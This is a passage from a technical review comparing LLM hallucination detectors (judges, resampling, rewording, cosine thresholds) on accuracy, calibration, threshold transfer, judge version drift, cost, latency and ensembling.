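Semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error, although it ranks answers barely better than chance. Of the 600 answers, 56.5% contained a hallucination, so a detector that always returned 0.565 would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. On the ARC-Challenge answers alone, where only 2.5% contained a hallucination, the same detector would have a calibration error of 0.54. Good calibration on a mixture of domains is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on any one of them.

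The AUROCs also depend on the mixture of question sets. Pairing each of the 339 hallucinated answers with each of the 261 correct ones gives about 88,500 comparisons, and only 13% of them are between answers from the same set. A detector can do well on the rest by scoring every TruthfulQA answer above every ARC-Challenge answer. Within single sets, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA, 0.72 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.56 on Natural Questions. NLI had 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on Natural Questions. A new threshold can't restore the old performance when the ranking itself gets this much worse on new material.

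### Thresholds moved from one set to another

*HalluScan* also chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on each set and applied them to the others. The table shows the F1 averaged over the six detectors. The last row shows the F1 of a system that flags every answer, calculated from the base rates.

| Threshold tuned on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
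| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No tuning, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds seem to fail on ARC-Challenge. They do no better than flagging everything (last row) on the two sets with high base rates, and clearly worse on TruthfulQA, although they seem to transfer well between those two sets. This is true even of thresholds tuned and tested on the same set, which is odd because flagging everything was presumably among the options.

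F1 would vary widely here even if the detectors behaved identically on all three sets. At 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, F1 is 0.89 when the base rate is 93% and 0.28 when it is 2.5%. *HalluScan* attributes the pattern mainly to class frequencies. The experiment is good evidence that a threshold chosen for F1 at one base rate works badly at another, but it can't show how much the scores shifted. A table of recall and false alarm rates for each pair of sets would have separated the effect of the base rate from that of the shift in scores.

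### Three detectors that pointed the wrong way

*HalluScan* reports that semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval all scored correct answers slightly higher than hallucinated ones, so it reversed the three scores before computing the results above. It attributes the semantic entropy result to small models' tendency to converge on one popular misconception when wrong but to word correct answers in varied ways. The judge and retrieval scores were nearly the same for every answer, so they barely separated correct answers from hallucinated ones, whether reversed or not.

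The pooled figures are weak evidence of a reversal. Without the correction, the AUROCs are 0.473 for semantic entropy, 0.490 for the judge and 0.546 for retrieval. With this many answers, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, so all three are compatible with chance. Retrieval also did better before the correction than after it.

Before the correction, semantic entropy had separate AUROCs of 0.30 on ARC-Challenge and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, so reversing the score helped on the first set and hurt on the second. An operator would therefore need labels from each domain to decide whether to reverse it there. About 16 hallucinated and 16 correct answers are enough to distinguish an observed AUROC of 0.30 from chance, while 0.40 takes about 64 of each. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.40 only raises it to 0.60, so the labels may show that a different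 detector would be a better choice.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar failure in white-box classifiers that predict hallucinations from individual neurons. Some classifiers trained on one domain did worse than chance on another. The paper concludes that each new domain needs its own labels and a retrained classifier.

*HalluScan* has several other limits. All its language models, including the judges, were small enough to run on a single modest GPU, so the judge's score of 0.510 is weak evidence of how a judge such as GPT-5.4 would perform. The automatic labels identified only five hallucinations on ARC-Challenge, all from one model. That is suspiciously few for models of this size on difficult questions, and the labels may have missed some. The experiment ran once, with one random seed. The paper defines its best detector as a self-rating but elsewhere describes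 it as measuring the similarity of several responses.

### A new version of the judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning research proposals, with the same prompt and settings. Grading a proposal is more open-ended than checking an answer against a source, so hallucination verdicts may be steadier across versions. Still, the study shows three ways an update can disturb a threshold.

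Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mostly a shift in scores, so a new threshold can correct most of its effect on the average. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment to the old scores reproduces both changes. Gemma 4 did, however, separate sound proposals from flawed ones much better.

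Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so a threshold on its scores has to treat nearly all of them alike. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading them might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version did not give such uniform scores when it graded code reviews, so a test on one task doesn't show that a judge will work on another.

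Closed models changed too. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. Recalibrating on 48 proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%. Before recalibration, the shift measured on those 48 alone was smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of them crossed the cutoff.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably stricter or better judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes among models that graded essays. All five changed the severity of the grades, but the direction and size of the change were not consistent within a model family. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

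### A new embedding model or a new answering model

A semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, started with a cosine cutoff of 0.55 for the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. When they applied the same cutoff to gte-base, every lookup found a match, because random pairs of questions averaged a similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 under that model. A hallucination detector that used gte-base with this cutoff would pass almost everything.

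Kulkarni and colleagues fixed this without labels. The old cutoff had been the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour, so they set the new one at the median of gte-base's distribution, 0.85. For a detector, this would roughly restore the old flag rate, but it would not show that the flags were right. Matching the distributions can also carry over a bad threshold. On two of the three datasets, a judge found that only 2.1% to 3.9% of sampled matches at the MiniLM cutoff could properly share an answer.

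Tacheny's correction converts each model's cosines to human similarity ratings, but some differences between models remain. Any two of the six embedding models disagreed in 8% to 15% of comparisons about which of two text pairs was more similar. The correction can't remove these disagreements because it uses an increasing curve, which preserves each model's ordering of the pairs.

A resampling detector scores answers sampled from the answering model, so replacing that model changes the scores. In the study of financial questions described earlier, flagging every answer that was not unanimous caught a far larger share of errors for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen3-8B, but the false alarm rate for Llama-3.1-8B was more than five times as high.

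A judge or a trained classifier only reads the answer, so it is more likely to keep working when the model changes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematical problems that also worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that white-box classifiers trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text from others. These results are encouraging about ranking, but a detector that ranks a new model's answers well can still need a new threshold.

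Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less portable across models, domains and definitions of an error. How the training errors were obtained also matters, because some benchmarks provoke errors by withholding the passage needed to answer a question, and so overrepresent mistakes caused by missing passages.

### Which changes require a new threshold

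"Retune" below means scoring labelled answers again and choosing a new threshold. "Check" means first labelling a sample of new answers to see whether the old threshold still works.

| What changes | Judge | Resampling or rewording | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Recalculate from known error rates | Recalculate from known error rates | Recalculate from known error rates |
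| Subject or type of question | Retune | Retune | Retune |
| Answering model or its temperature | Check | Retune | Check |
| Judge model or prompt | Retune | Retune if a language model compares the answers | No effect |
| Embedding model | No effect | Retune if the detector compares embeddings | Retune |
| Number of samples or rewordings | Retune if the score averages several verdicts | Retune | No effect |
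| How the text is split | Retune | Retune if the detector scores separate sentences | Retune |

Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a provider can change a judge behind an API without announcing it. Requesting a dated version reduces the risk, but Zhang and Yang caution that this does not guarantee frozen weights. Operators should therefore run checks on a schedule as well as after known updates.

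### Rerunning a fixed labelled set

The most direct check is to keep a set of labelled answers and rescore it after each change. Because the answers and labels stay the same, any shift in a judge's scores beyond random variation must come from the judge or the software around it.

Comparing the two judges' verdicts on each answer detects smaller changes than comparing their recall figures. Suppose the old judge flags 80 of 100 hallucinated answers and the new one flags 70. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the difference could be chance. But suppose 12 answers went from flagged to passed and two went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

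Zhang and Yang propose three checks for a new version of a judge, done in order and using about 200 judge calls. The operator first looks for a collapse in the scores, such as more than half falling on one value, and rejects the new version if they have collapsed. The operator then checks whether the ranking of the items has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version. If it has, the operator should keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one. If the ranking has held but more than 10% of items cross the cutoff, recalibration should be enough. These limits are a starting point for other tasks, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing part of their data.

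For silent changes, Li proposes rescoring the fixed set continuously. In his main setup, the judge rescored one of 200 items with human quality scores after every five live items. A statistical test then compared the judge's gap from the human scores with the gap at the start. The test works like a series of bets that the gap has changed, with an alarm if a starting stake of 1 grows to 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, so an operator can check after every item without increasing that chance. When Li instead repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after every observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

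To imitate an unannounced update, he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 live items. With only 50 labelled items, rescored after every 20 live ones, it detected the change in four of 60 runs. Until the test detects such a change, a hallucination detector may judge hundreds of answers against the wrong threshold.

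A fixed set cannot show that users have started asking about something new. It also works less well for resampling, because the updated answering model writes different answers to the stored questions, and the old labels don't apply to them. The questions and reference answers can be reused, but someone has to label the new answers.

### Watching live traffic

The flag rate is easy to track and needs no labels, but it can show only that something has changed, not what. With the detector from the start of this section and a base rate of 2.5%, about 12% of answers get a flag. If that rises to 17%, the base rate could have reached 10%, in which case 47% of the flags are right and the product needs fixing. The false alarm rate could also have gone from 10% to about 15% with the base rate unchanged, in which case only 12% of the flags are right and the detector needs retuning.

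The flag rate can also stay the same when recall falls and the false alarm rate rises. At a base rate of 20%, a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% give a flag rate of 24%. If recall falls to 40% and the false alarm rate doubles to 20%, the flag rate is still 24%, but precision drops from 67% to 33%. Plotting the whole distribution of scores gives more warning than the flag rate alone, and it would immediately show a collapse like Mistral's.

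Only fresh labels can show whether the detector handles new kinds of error. Labelling 100 recently flagged answers measures a precision of 17% to within about 7 points. Misses are much harder to monitor, because at a base rate of 2.5% a random sample of 100 answers contains only two or three hallucinations on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. A small monthly sample can therefore reveal a sharp rise in false alarms quickly but may take many months to reveal a fall in recall.

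Pooling data can hide a problem confined to one group of users or topics. In Li's simulations, the product's quality dropped on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop at any of the three sampling rates he tried, while one that tracked topics separately did. Setting a separate threshold for each group addresses the same problem, but each group needs its own labels. At a base rate of 2.5%, finding the 19 hallucinated examples needed for a conformal limit of 5% means reading about 760 answers from each group.

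Weighting can make existing labels reusable if only the mix of topics has changed. Suppose 25 of 100 hallucinations in the calibration set concern medicine, but medicine now accounts for 75% of hallucinations in use. Each medical example then gets a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1/3. If recall is 60% on medicine and 90% elsewhere, the weighted estimate is 67.5%, compared with 82.5% before. The weighted estimate is less certain, because the 100 weighted examples carry about as much information as 43 unweighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the distribution of scores within each topic has not changed, and it cannot correct for a topic that has no examples in the calibration set.

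## Accuracy, cost, portability and interpretability compared

Tuning a threshold doesn't change the scores a detector returns, so the choice of detector matters at least as much as the threshold. Detectors differ in how well they rank answers, what each check costs, which answers they can score, and what they give a reviewer to read.

### Text-only detectors on 17 datasets

OpenHalDet, a June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of detectors on shared answers. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, answering from retrieved passages, summarization, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual reading. Four open models answered the questions, then generated five more samples per question at temperature 1.0. Every detector used the same answers and samples.

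Only three of the 16 detectors work from text alone. One asks the model to state its confidence, while SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity, which measures shared wording, compare the samples. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the datasets, calculated from the published results for each type of task, and lists SelfCheckGPT twice, once with BERTScore and once with an NLI model. The last row is self-evaluation, in which the model labels its own answer true or false and the score is the probability it assigned to "False". This needs token probabilities, so it isn't a black-box method, but it is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a judge.

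| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Average of these four | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is usually more reliable than asking for confidence. This holds for the two Llama models, but the advantage almost disappears on the Qwen models, even though the comparisons need five extra answers and a stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens. Consistent errors are a likely reason, since Qwen3-8B made them far more often than Llama-3.1-8B in Wang's study of financial questions. Self-evaluation, which doesn't depend on the samples disagreeing,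 did slightly better on the Qwen models than on the Llama ones.

The best text-only detector also changes with the task:

| Task | Best on Llama-3.1-8B | Best on Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NLI, 0.74 | Stated confidence, 0.64 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | NLI, 0.71 | NLI, 0.70 |
| Summaries | NLI, 0.64 | NLI, 0.59 |
| Mathematics | NLI, 0.81 | Lexical similarity, 0.82 |
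| Science theorems | BERTScore, 0.74 | Lexical similarity, 0.66 |
| Program code | BERTScore, 0.67 | NLI, 0.63 |
| Tool calls | BERTScore, 0.79 | BERTScore, 0.70 |
| Multilingual reading | BERTScore, 0.74 | NLI, 0.68 |

The NLI comparison scored 0.81 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.61 with Qwen3-14B. An operator who chose it based on the Llama results would have gotten much worse results with Qwen than by measuring shared wording. Summaries were the hardest task for both models, probably because two faithful summaries of an article can include different details.

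Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only detectors averaged slightly higher than the gray-box and white-box groups on both question answering and summaries. Being limited to text hurt most on tool calls, where the best text-only detector reached 0.79 and a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.93.

### Judges against resampling, without a source

The main evidence directly comparing judges with resampling comes from Bouchard and Chauhan's study. Its early version used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The detectors either compared each answer with 15 more samples or had one of the two models judge it. The table gives results for Gemini's answers. F1 here measures how well a detector picks out correct answers. The last two columns show how many of the answers that passed were correct.

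| Benchmark | Type of answer | F1, resampling | F1, judge | Passed answers correct, resampling | Passed answers correct, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | Multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.75 | 69% | 74% |
| AI2-ARC | Multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.86 | 92% | 93% |
| GSM8K | Number | 0.58 | 0.34 | 64% | 28% |
| SVAMP | Number | 0.89 | 0.60 | 86% | 71% |
| NQ-Open | Short text | 0.57 | 0.48 | 51% | 34% |
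| PopQA | Short text | 0.53 | 0.42 | 43% | 28% |

Resampling had the higher F1 on all six question sets. On the multiple-choice sets, the judge rejected more correct answers than resampling did, but the answers it passed were correct slightly more often. The judge was weakest on arithmetic. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, and 71% of the answers the judge passed were correct, so the judge did little better than passing answers at random. On NQ-Open, Gemini answered 28% of the questions correctly. Of the answers the judge passed, 34% were correct, compared with 51% of those resampling passed.

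The comparison somewhat favours resampling. The table reports the best of six ways to compare samples but the better of only two judges, and resampling used 15 extra answers while the judge wrote a few words. The search for a cutoff also seems to have excluded zero, so an answer that the judge labelled incorrect could never be accepted. Accepting every SVAMP answer would have given an F1 of 0.82, well above the judge's 0.60. But AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, and the judge's AUROC on SVAMP was only 0.51.

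Judges can sometimes check arithmetic. In the results from Li and colleagues, self-evaluation had an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on mathematics, depending on the model, and that average includes SVAMP. Their models were newer and wrote out the working, which gives a grader something to check. They also used the probability of "False" as the score, which allows finer distinctions than three fixed replies. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

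In a workshop version of their paper, which used four answering models, Bouchard and Chauhan call NLI-based comparisons of resampled answers strong baselines, but report that they cost more to run and become less effective when the answers vary little.

### What changes when the judge has the source

In Sinha's *The Semantic Illusion*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged only 7% of correct HaluEval answers, while embeddings did far worse. This seems to favour judges, but Bouchard and Chauhan compared judges with resampling rather than embeddings, so the two results can both be right. The judges also had different evidence. GPT-4o-mini read the source text along with the answer, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan describe their task, in the final version of their paper (November 2025), as closed-book, meaning the detector has no source to consult.

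If the prompt includes the library notice from earlier, a judge only has to compare "four weeks" with "three weeks". Without the notice, the judge would have to rely on its training data, which is unlikely to include one library's loan period. Resampling may still catch the error, because a model that is guessing might answer two, three and four weeks on different attempts. It would miss the error if the model gave the same typical loan period every time.

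Results from studies that supplied a source can be put roughly on the same scale as the AUROCs above. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = ½ (1 + recall − false alarm rate)

which is the same as balanced accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's 67% recall and 7% false alarm rate on HaluEval therefore amount to an AUROC of 0.80. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 85.1% on RAGTruth summaries amounts to 0.85. The best text-only detector on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet reached 0.71. The answers and labels were different, so the gap of 0.14 is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with an advantage for a strong judge that has the source.

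Asking a small model for a single true-or-false label on a long answer seems to be a poor check, even when the answer rests on a source. On RAGTruth, self-evaluation by the two Qwen models scored 0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for SelfCheckGPT with NLI. *HalluScan* reports a similarly weak result for its judge, a small model with an AUROC of 0.51.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* compares six groups of detection metrics on four datasets and the output of 37 language models. Evaluation by a language model, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall. The metrics often disagreed with human judgements, and larger models did not consistently improve them.

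Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, offers a way to predict which detector can catch an error. It sorts errors by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens high probability:

| | High token probability | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary | Drift: resampling | Confabulation: resampling or token probabilities |
| Answers repeat | Entrenched: independent judge | Knotted: token probabilities |

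Someone who has only a model's text output can't use token probabilities, so a judge is also the main option for detecting the errors Chauhan calls "knotted". Whether the judge catches an entrenched error depends on whether it learned the same falsehood.

### How far the benchmarks could be misleading

Wrong labels lower every detector's score. Suppose a share *e*₁ of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share *e*₂ of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

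measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. Label errors could therefore account for some of the low figures in OpenHalDet, where GPT-4o-mini assigned all the labels. But when detectors are scored on the same answers, such errors shrink the gaps between them without changing their order, so they can't explain why resampling scored 0.88 on SVAMP and the judge only 0.51.

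Labelling errors that correlate with detectors' scores can change how the detectors rank. If the labelling rule tends to mark long answers wrong, a detector whose score rises with length will look more accurate than it is. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the labelling model, so GPT-4o-mini's labels are safer for testing resampling than for testing a judge from the GPT-4o family.

Answer format can matter as much as the detector. Bouchard and Chauhan found that semantic entropy was the best resampling score on SVAMP, at 0.88. Li and colleagues report 0.51 to 0.62 for a version of it on SVAMP and GSM8K together. Their version used token probabilities and five samples instead of 15, but the format of the answers probably matters more. If two written solutions reach the same number by different steps, an NLI model may put them in separate clusters. Comparing only the final numbers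 would avoid this.

These effects are large enough that the gaps of one or two hundredths between some detectors in OpenHalDet are not a good reason to buy one over another. The advantage of a strong judge with access to a source is more convincing because it is larger and appears in several studies, though most of those studies used material from older models.

### What one check costs

Suppose a product uses a 2,000-token source to answer a 50-token question in 300 tokens, and every language model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each instruction adds about 50 tokens to the input.

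| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2,050 | 300 | $0.0071 |
| One judge call with a short reason | 2,400 | 100 | $0.0058 |
| Five resamples | 10,250 | 1,500 | $0.0355 |
| Five resamples, compared by a language model | 13,750 | 1,525 | $0.0428 |
| Four rewordings, with checks and comparisons | 11,900 | 1,440 | $0.0382 |

The judge adds about 80% to the cost of the original answer, or $5.80 per 1,000 answers. Resampling adds 500%, or $35.50 per 1,000.

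The comparison in the fourth row takes one short call per sample. Comparing sentence by sentence costs much more. For a 12-sentence answer, SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant makes 60 calls of about 375 input tokens each. Together they cost around $0.046, more than the samples themselves. An NLI model on the operator's own hardware avoids these API charges.

The cost in the rewordings row covers writing four new questions, checking that they mean the same as the original, answering them, and comparing the results. SAC3's full version also asks a second model the original question and the rewordings, which raises the total to about $0.08 at the same prices.

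Embedding the source and the answer takes 2,300 tokens. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, this costs about $0.0002. If the operator has already stored the source's embeddings, only the answer needs embedding, and the cost drops to $0.00003.

The sixfold gap between judging and resampling depends on the lengths involved. With *m* samples, a source of *S* tokens, a question of *Q*, an answer of *A*, an instruction of *I* and a verdict of *V*, and with input and output prices *i* and *o*, the costs are

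resampling = *m* [(*S* + *Q*) *i* + *A* *o*]

judge = (*S* + *Q* + *A* + *I*) *i* + *V* *o*

As the source gets longer, the ratio approaches *m*, which is 5 here. As the answer gets longer, it approaches *m* × *o*/*i*, or 25, because resampling generates the answer again at the output price, while the judge reads it at the input price. The cost difference can disappear for very short answers without a source. With a 50-token question and a ten-token answer, five samples cost $0.0010 and a judge that writes 100 tokens costs $0.0012.

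Caching narrows the gap, because many providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. If each resample gets a 90% discount on the source, the five samples cost $0.0175. A judge from another provider can't use that cache, so it still costs $0.0058, and the ratio falls from six to three. Resampling costs a similar amount, $0.0191, if the API returns five outputs from one request and bills the prompt once.

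Providers generally bill reasoning as output, so a judge that reasons for about 3,000 tokens would cost as much as the five resamples. But if the answering model also reasons before each reply, resampling incurs the cost of that reasoning five times. The judge can also be a cheaper model than the one it checks, whereas resamples must come from the model that wrote the answer.

Li and colleagues measure how long each detector takes to process 100 answers on fixed hardware, including preparation and any training. Methods that generate repeated answers were consistently the slowest, and detectors with similar AUROCs could differ greatly in speed. The extra samples helped least on question answering, while the methods that generate them were more competitive on reasoning and code. Several comparison methods can use the same samples, so trying BERTScore, NLI and lexical similarity takes little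 more time than trying one of them.

API charges may still be a minor part of the total cost. In the example, resampling costs about $30 more per 1,000 answers than judging. At the earlier prices of $1 for a false alarm and $5 for a miss, it would pay for itself if it avoided 30 more false alarms or six more misses than judging did. If each label takes $1 of someone's time, 200 labels cost as much as about 34,000 judge calls.

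### How long the user waits

The cheaper design can be the slower one. A judge can't start until the answer is complete, while resampling can start as soon as the user asks the question. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes three seconds. Five samples generated in parallel finish at about the same time as the answer, leaving only the comparison. A judge that writes 100 tokens takes another second, plus the time to read the prompt. If the provider's rate limits force the samples to run one after another, they take 15 seconds.

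Comparing answers can also be slow. Semantic entropy may have to test every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 30 NLI passes for six answers and 240 for the 16 that Bouchard and Chauhan used. Comparing each sample only with the answer shown takes 10 passes for six answers and 30 for 16. Where speed matters, Bouchard and Chauhan advise against scores based on NLI, BERTScore or BLEURT (a model trained to imitate human ratings of text similarity) and suggest a faster comparison or a judge instead.

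If a product displays the answer word by word, the user will have read most of it before any check on the whole answer can finish. The operator then has to delay the text, check it in parts or add a warning afterwards.

### Stored answers, fixed temperatures and one-off actions

A judge and a cosine threshold can score any saved answer, including one from a model that no longer exists. MetaRAG can too, because it alters the claims in the answer and checks them against the source. InterrogateLLM can use other models to reconstruct the question, so it doesn't strictly need the model that wrote the answer.

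Resampling and rewording need the original model in its original setting, including the system prompt, retrieved passages, earlier conversation and temperature. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the operator can only sample from another one, and disagreement may then reflect a difference between the two models rather than uncertainty in the first. A team that may want to audit old answers by resampling should therefore generate and store the extra samples at the same time as the answers.

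Resampling is easy to use with different providers for live traffic because it needs only text. The toolkit described in *UQLM* (2025) accepts any chat model that works with LangChain, software that gives different models a common interface. The same code will run on a new model, but the operator has to set the threshold again.

An API that fixes the temperature, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra, still allows resampling, but the operator can't raise the temperature to get more varied answers. Before building a detector, the operator can check whether the answers vary enough by asking 50 typical questions six times each and counting how many produce any disagreement in meaning. If only five do, the other 45 all get the lowest possible disagreement score, and no threshold can separate their correct answers from their wrong ones. The operator should repeat the test regularly because the provider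 may change the default temperature.

Rerunning an agent is harder because each run might send an email, place an order or delete a file. The operator can instead sample the next action several times as text and execute nothing until the samples have been compared. The tool-call data in OpenHalDet is of this type. SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79 on this data, depending on the model, so disagreement between proposed calls carries some information.

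Checking answer stability becomes difficult over many steps. Each action depends on what earlier ones returned, and a web search may return different results on the second run. A complete rerun requires a copy of the environment, and five reruns of a 50-step task add 250 steps. A judge can instead read the agent's log afterwards, but the log must contain the actual results of the agent's actions. If it contains only the agent's report that it sent an email, the judge has no evidence that the email was sent.

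Privacy can also determine which detector to use. Resampling sends the text only to the provider that already has it. A judge from a second company receives the question, the answer and the source, which a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to share. A small judge, an NLI model or an embedding model can run on the operator's own machines.

### What the reviewer gets to read

When a detector flags an answer, someone has to decide whether the flag is right. A useful explanation reduces how much text they must check.

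A judge can name the claim it rejects and give a reason, such as "the notice gives three weeks". This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the judge generates it like any other text, and the reason may have had little to do with the verdict. In Zhang and Yang's tests, for example, Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments while giving nearly every proposal the same score.

A model judge writes its reply from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the reason can influence the verdict, but it may not.

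An operator can test whether a judge's stated reason explains its verdict by correcting the error the judge named and asking again. If "four weeks" becomes "three weeks" and the judge named no other fault, the answer should pass. Changing something the reason didn't mention, such as the word order, should not change the verdict. If 45 of 50 flagged answers pass after such a correction, the reasons account for about 90% of the verdicts, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A simpler safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage it relied on. Software can then check that the quotation appears in the source, though not whether the judge interpreted it correctly.

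Resampling shows the reviewer the conflicting answers. In the earlier library example, the reviewer would see four answers of 1962, one of 1958 and one of 1971, and could recompute the score of 0.48 from those groups. These answers are what produced the score, whereas a judge's written reason may not be what produced its score. They don't show which date is right, but they do show that the date needs checking. Conflicting answers to reworded questions can be even clearer. If a model says that 3691 is composite and also that its only factors are one and itself, the reviewer can see the contradiction without testing the number for factors.

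If all six answers repeat the same error, the reviewer can't detect it by comparing them. When the answers are long, the reviewer may have to read six biographies to find one conflicting date. Comparing sentence by sentence, as SelfCheckGPT does, narrows the search.

A cosine detector returns a similarity score. Showing the closest source passage beside the answer gives the reviewer a place to start checking, but a score of 0.96 doesn't show whether the remaining difference is a synonym or a missing "not". A judge's score without an explanation, such as 70 out of 100, is no easier to interpret, and nobody can recompute it from the text.

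### The designs side by side

The accuracy figures in this table come from different datasets, models and metrics, so they are only a rough guide. The label column assumes that the operator wants to know the detector's error rates, which requires labelled examples of both hallucinated and correct answers for every design.

| Design | Accuracy | Extra calls per answer | Access needed | What a reviewer sees | Labels needed |
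|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the source | AUROC of 0.63 to 0.85 for GPT-4o on summaries | One, or one per claim plus the splitting | Question, answer and source; stored answers work | A reason and, on request, a quoted passage | To measure errors; also to set a threshold if the verdict is graded |
| Judge without a source | AUROC of 0.51 on arithmetic with older models; little evidence on newer ones | One | Question and answer; stored answers work | A reason that may repeat a shared misconception | The same |
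| Resampling | AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72, averaged over 17 datasets | Five or more full answers, plus comparisons | The original model, with randomness on | Conflicting answers, if there are any | To set a threshold, and again when the answering model or temperature changes |
| Rewording the question | AUROC of 0.77 and 0.88 on open questions with 2023 models | Four or more full answers, plus rewriting, checks and comparisons | The original model | Conflicting answers and the questions that led to them | The same as resampling |
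| Altering the claims | F1 of 0.94 on 67 answers, with no other detector for comparison | Several per claim | Answer and source; stored answers work | A result for each altered claim | To set a threshold |
| Cosine threshold | Good on swapped answers; about 88% false alarms on RAGTruth at 95% recall | No language-model calls, only embeddings | Answer and source; stored answers work | A number and the closest passage | To set a threshold, including errors that stay on topic |

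## Combining detectors

Combining two detectors improves on the better one only if they make mistakes on different answers. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 of 100 hallucinations and wrongly flag 10 of 100 correct answers, and a system flags an answer when either detector does.

| How the mistakes overlap | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors make the same mistakes | 80 | 10 |
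| The mistakes are independent | 96 | 19 |
| The detectors share no mistakes | 100 | 20 |

Combining detectors increases recall but also adds false alarms, and lowering one detector's threshold would have a similar effect. A fair test therefore compares the combination's recall with each detector's recall at the same false alarm rate.

Before combining two detectors, an operator can run both on the same labelled answers to see how many hallucinations they both miss. If each misses 20 and 18 of those are the same, flagging every answer that either detector flags will catch at most two more hallucinations than one detector alone. Detectors that compare the same samples are likely to miss the same hallucinations, because when a model repeats an error in every sample, there is no disagreement for any of them to detect.

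### A weighted average of the scores

In a weighted ensemble, every detector scores every answer. Bouchard and Chauhan built one into their toolkit, uqlm:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w_K* *s_K*

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For the library answer of 1962, the semantic entropy score was 0.48. If a judge labels the answer incorrect, its score is 1. With weights of 0.6 for semantic entropy and 0.4 for the judge, the combined score is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.69. A panel of judges with equal votes uses the same formula with equal weights.

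A detector's weight alone can be misleading, because its influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If one detector's scores all lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and another's range from 0 to 1, equal weights give the second far more influence on the ranking.

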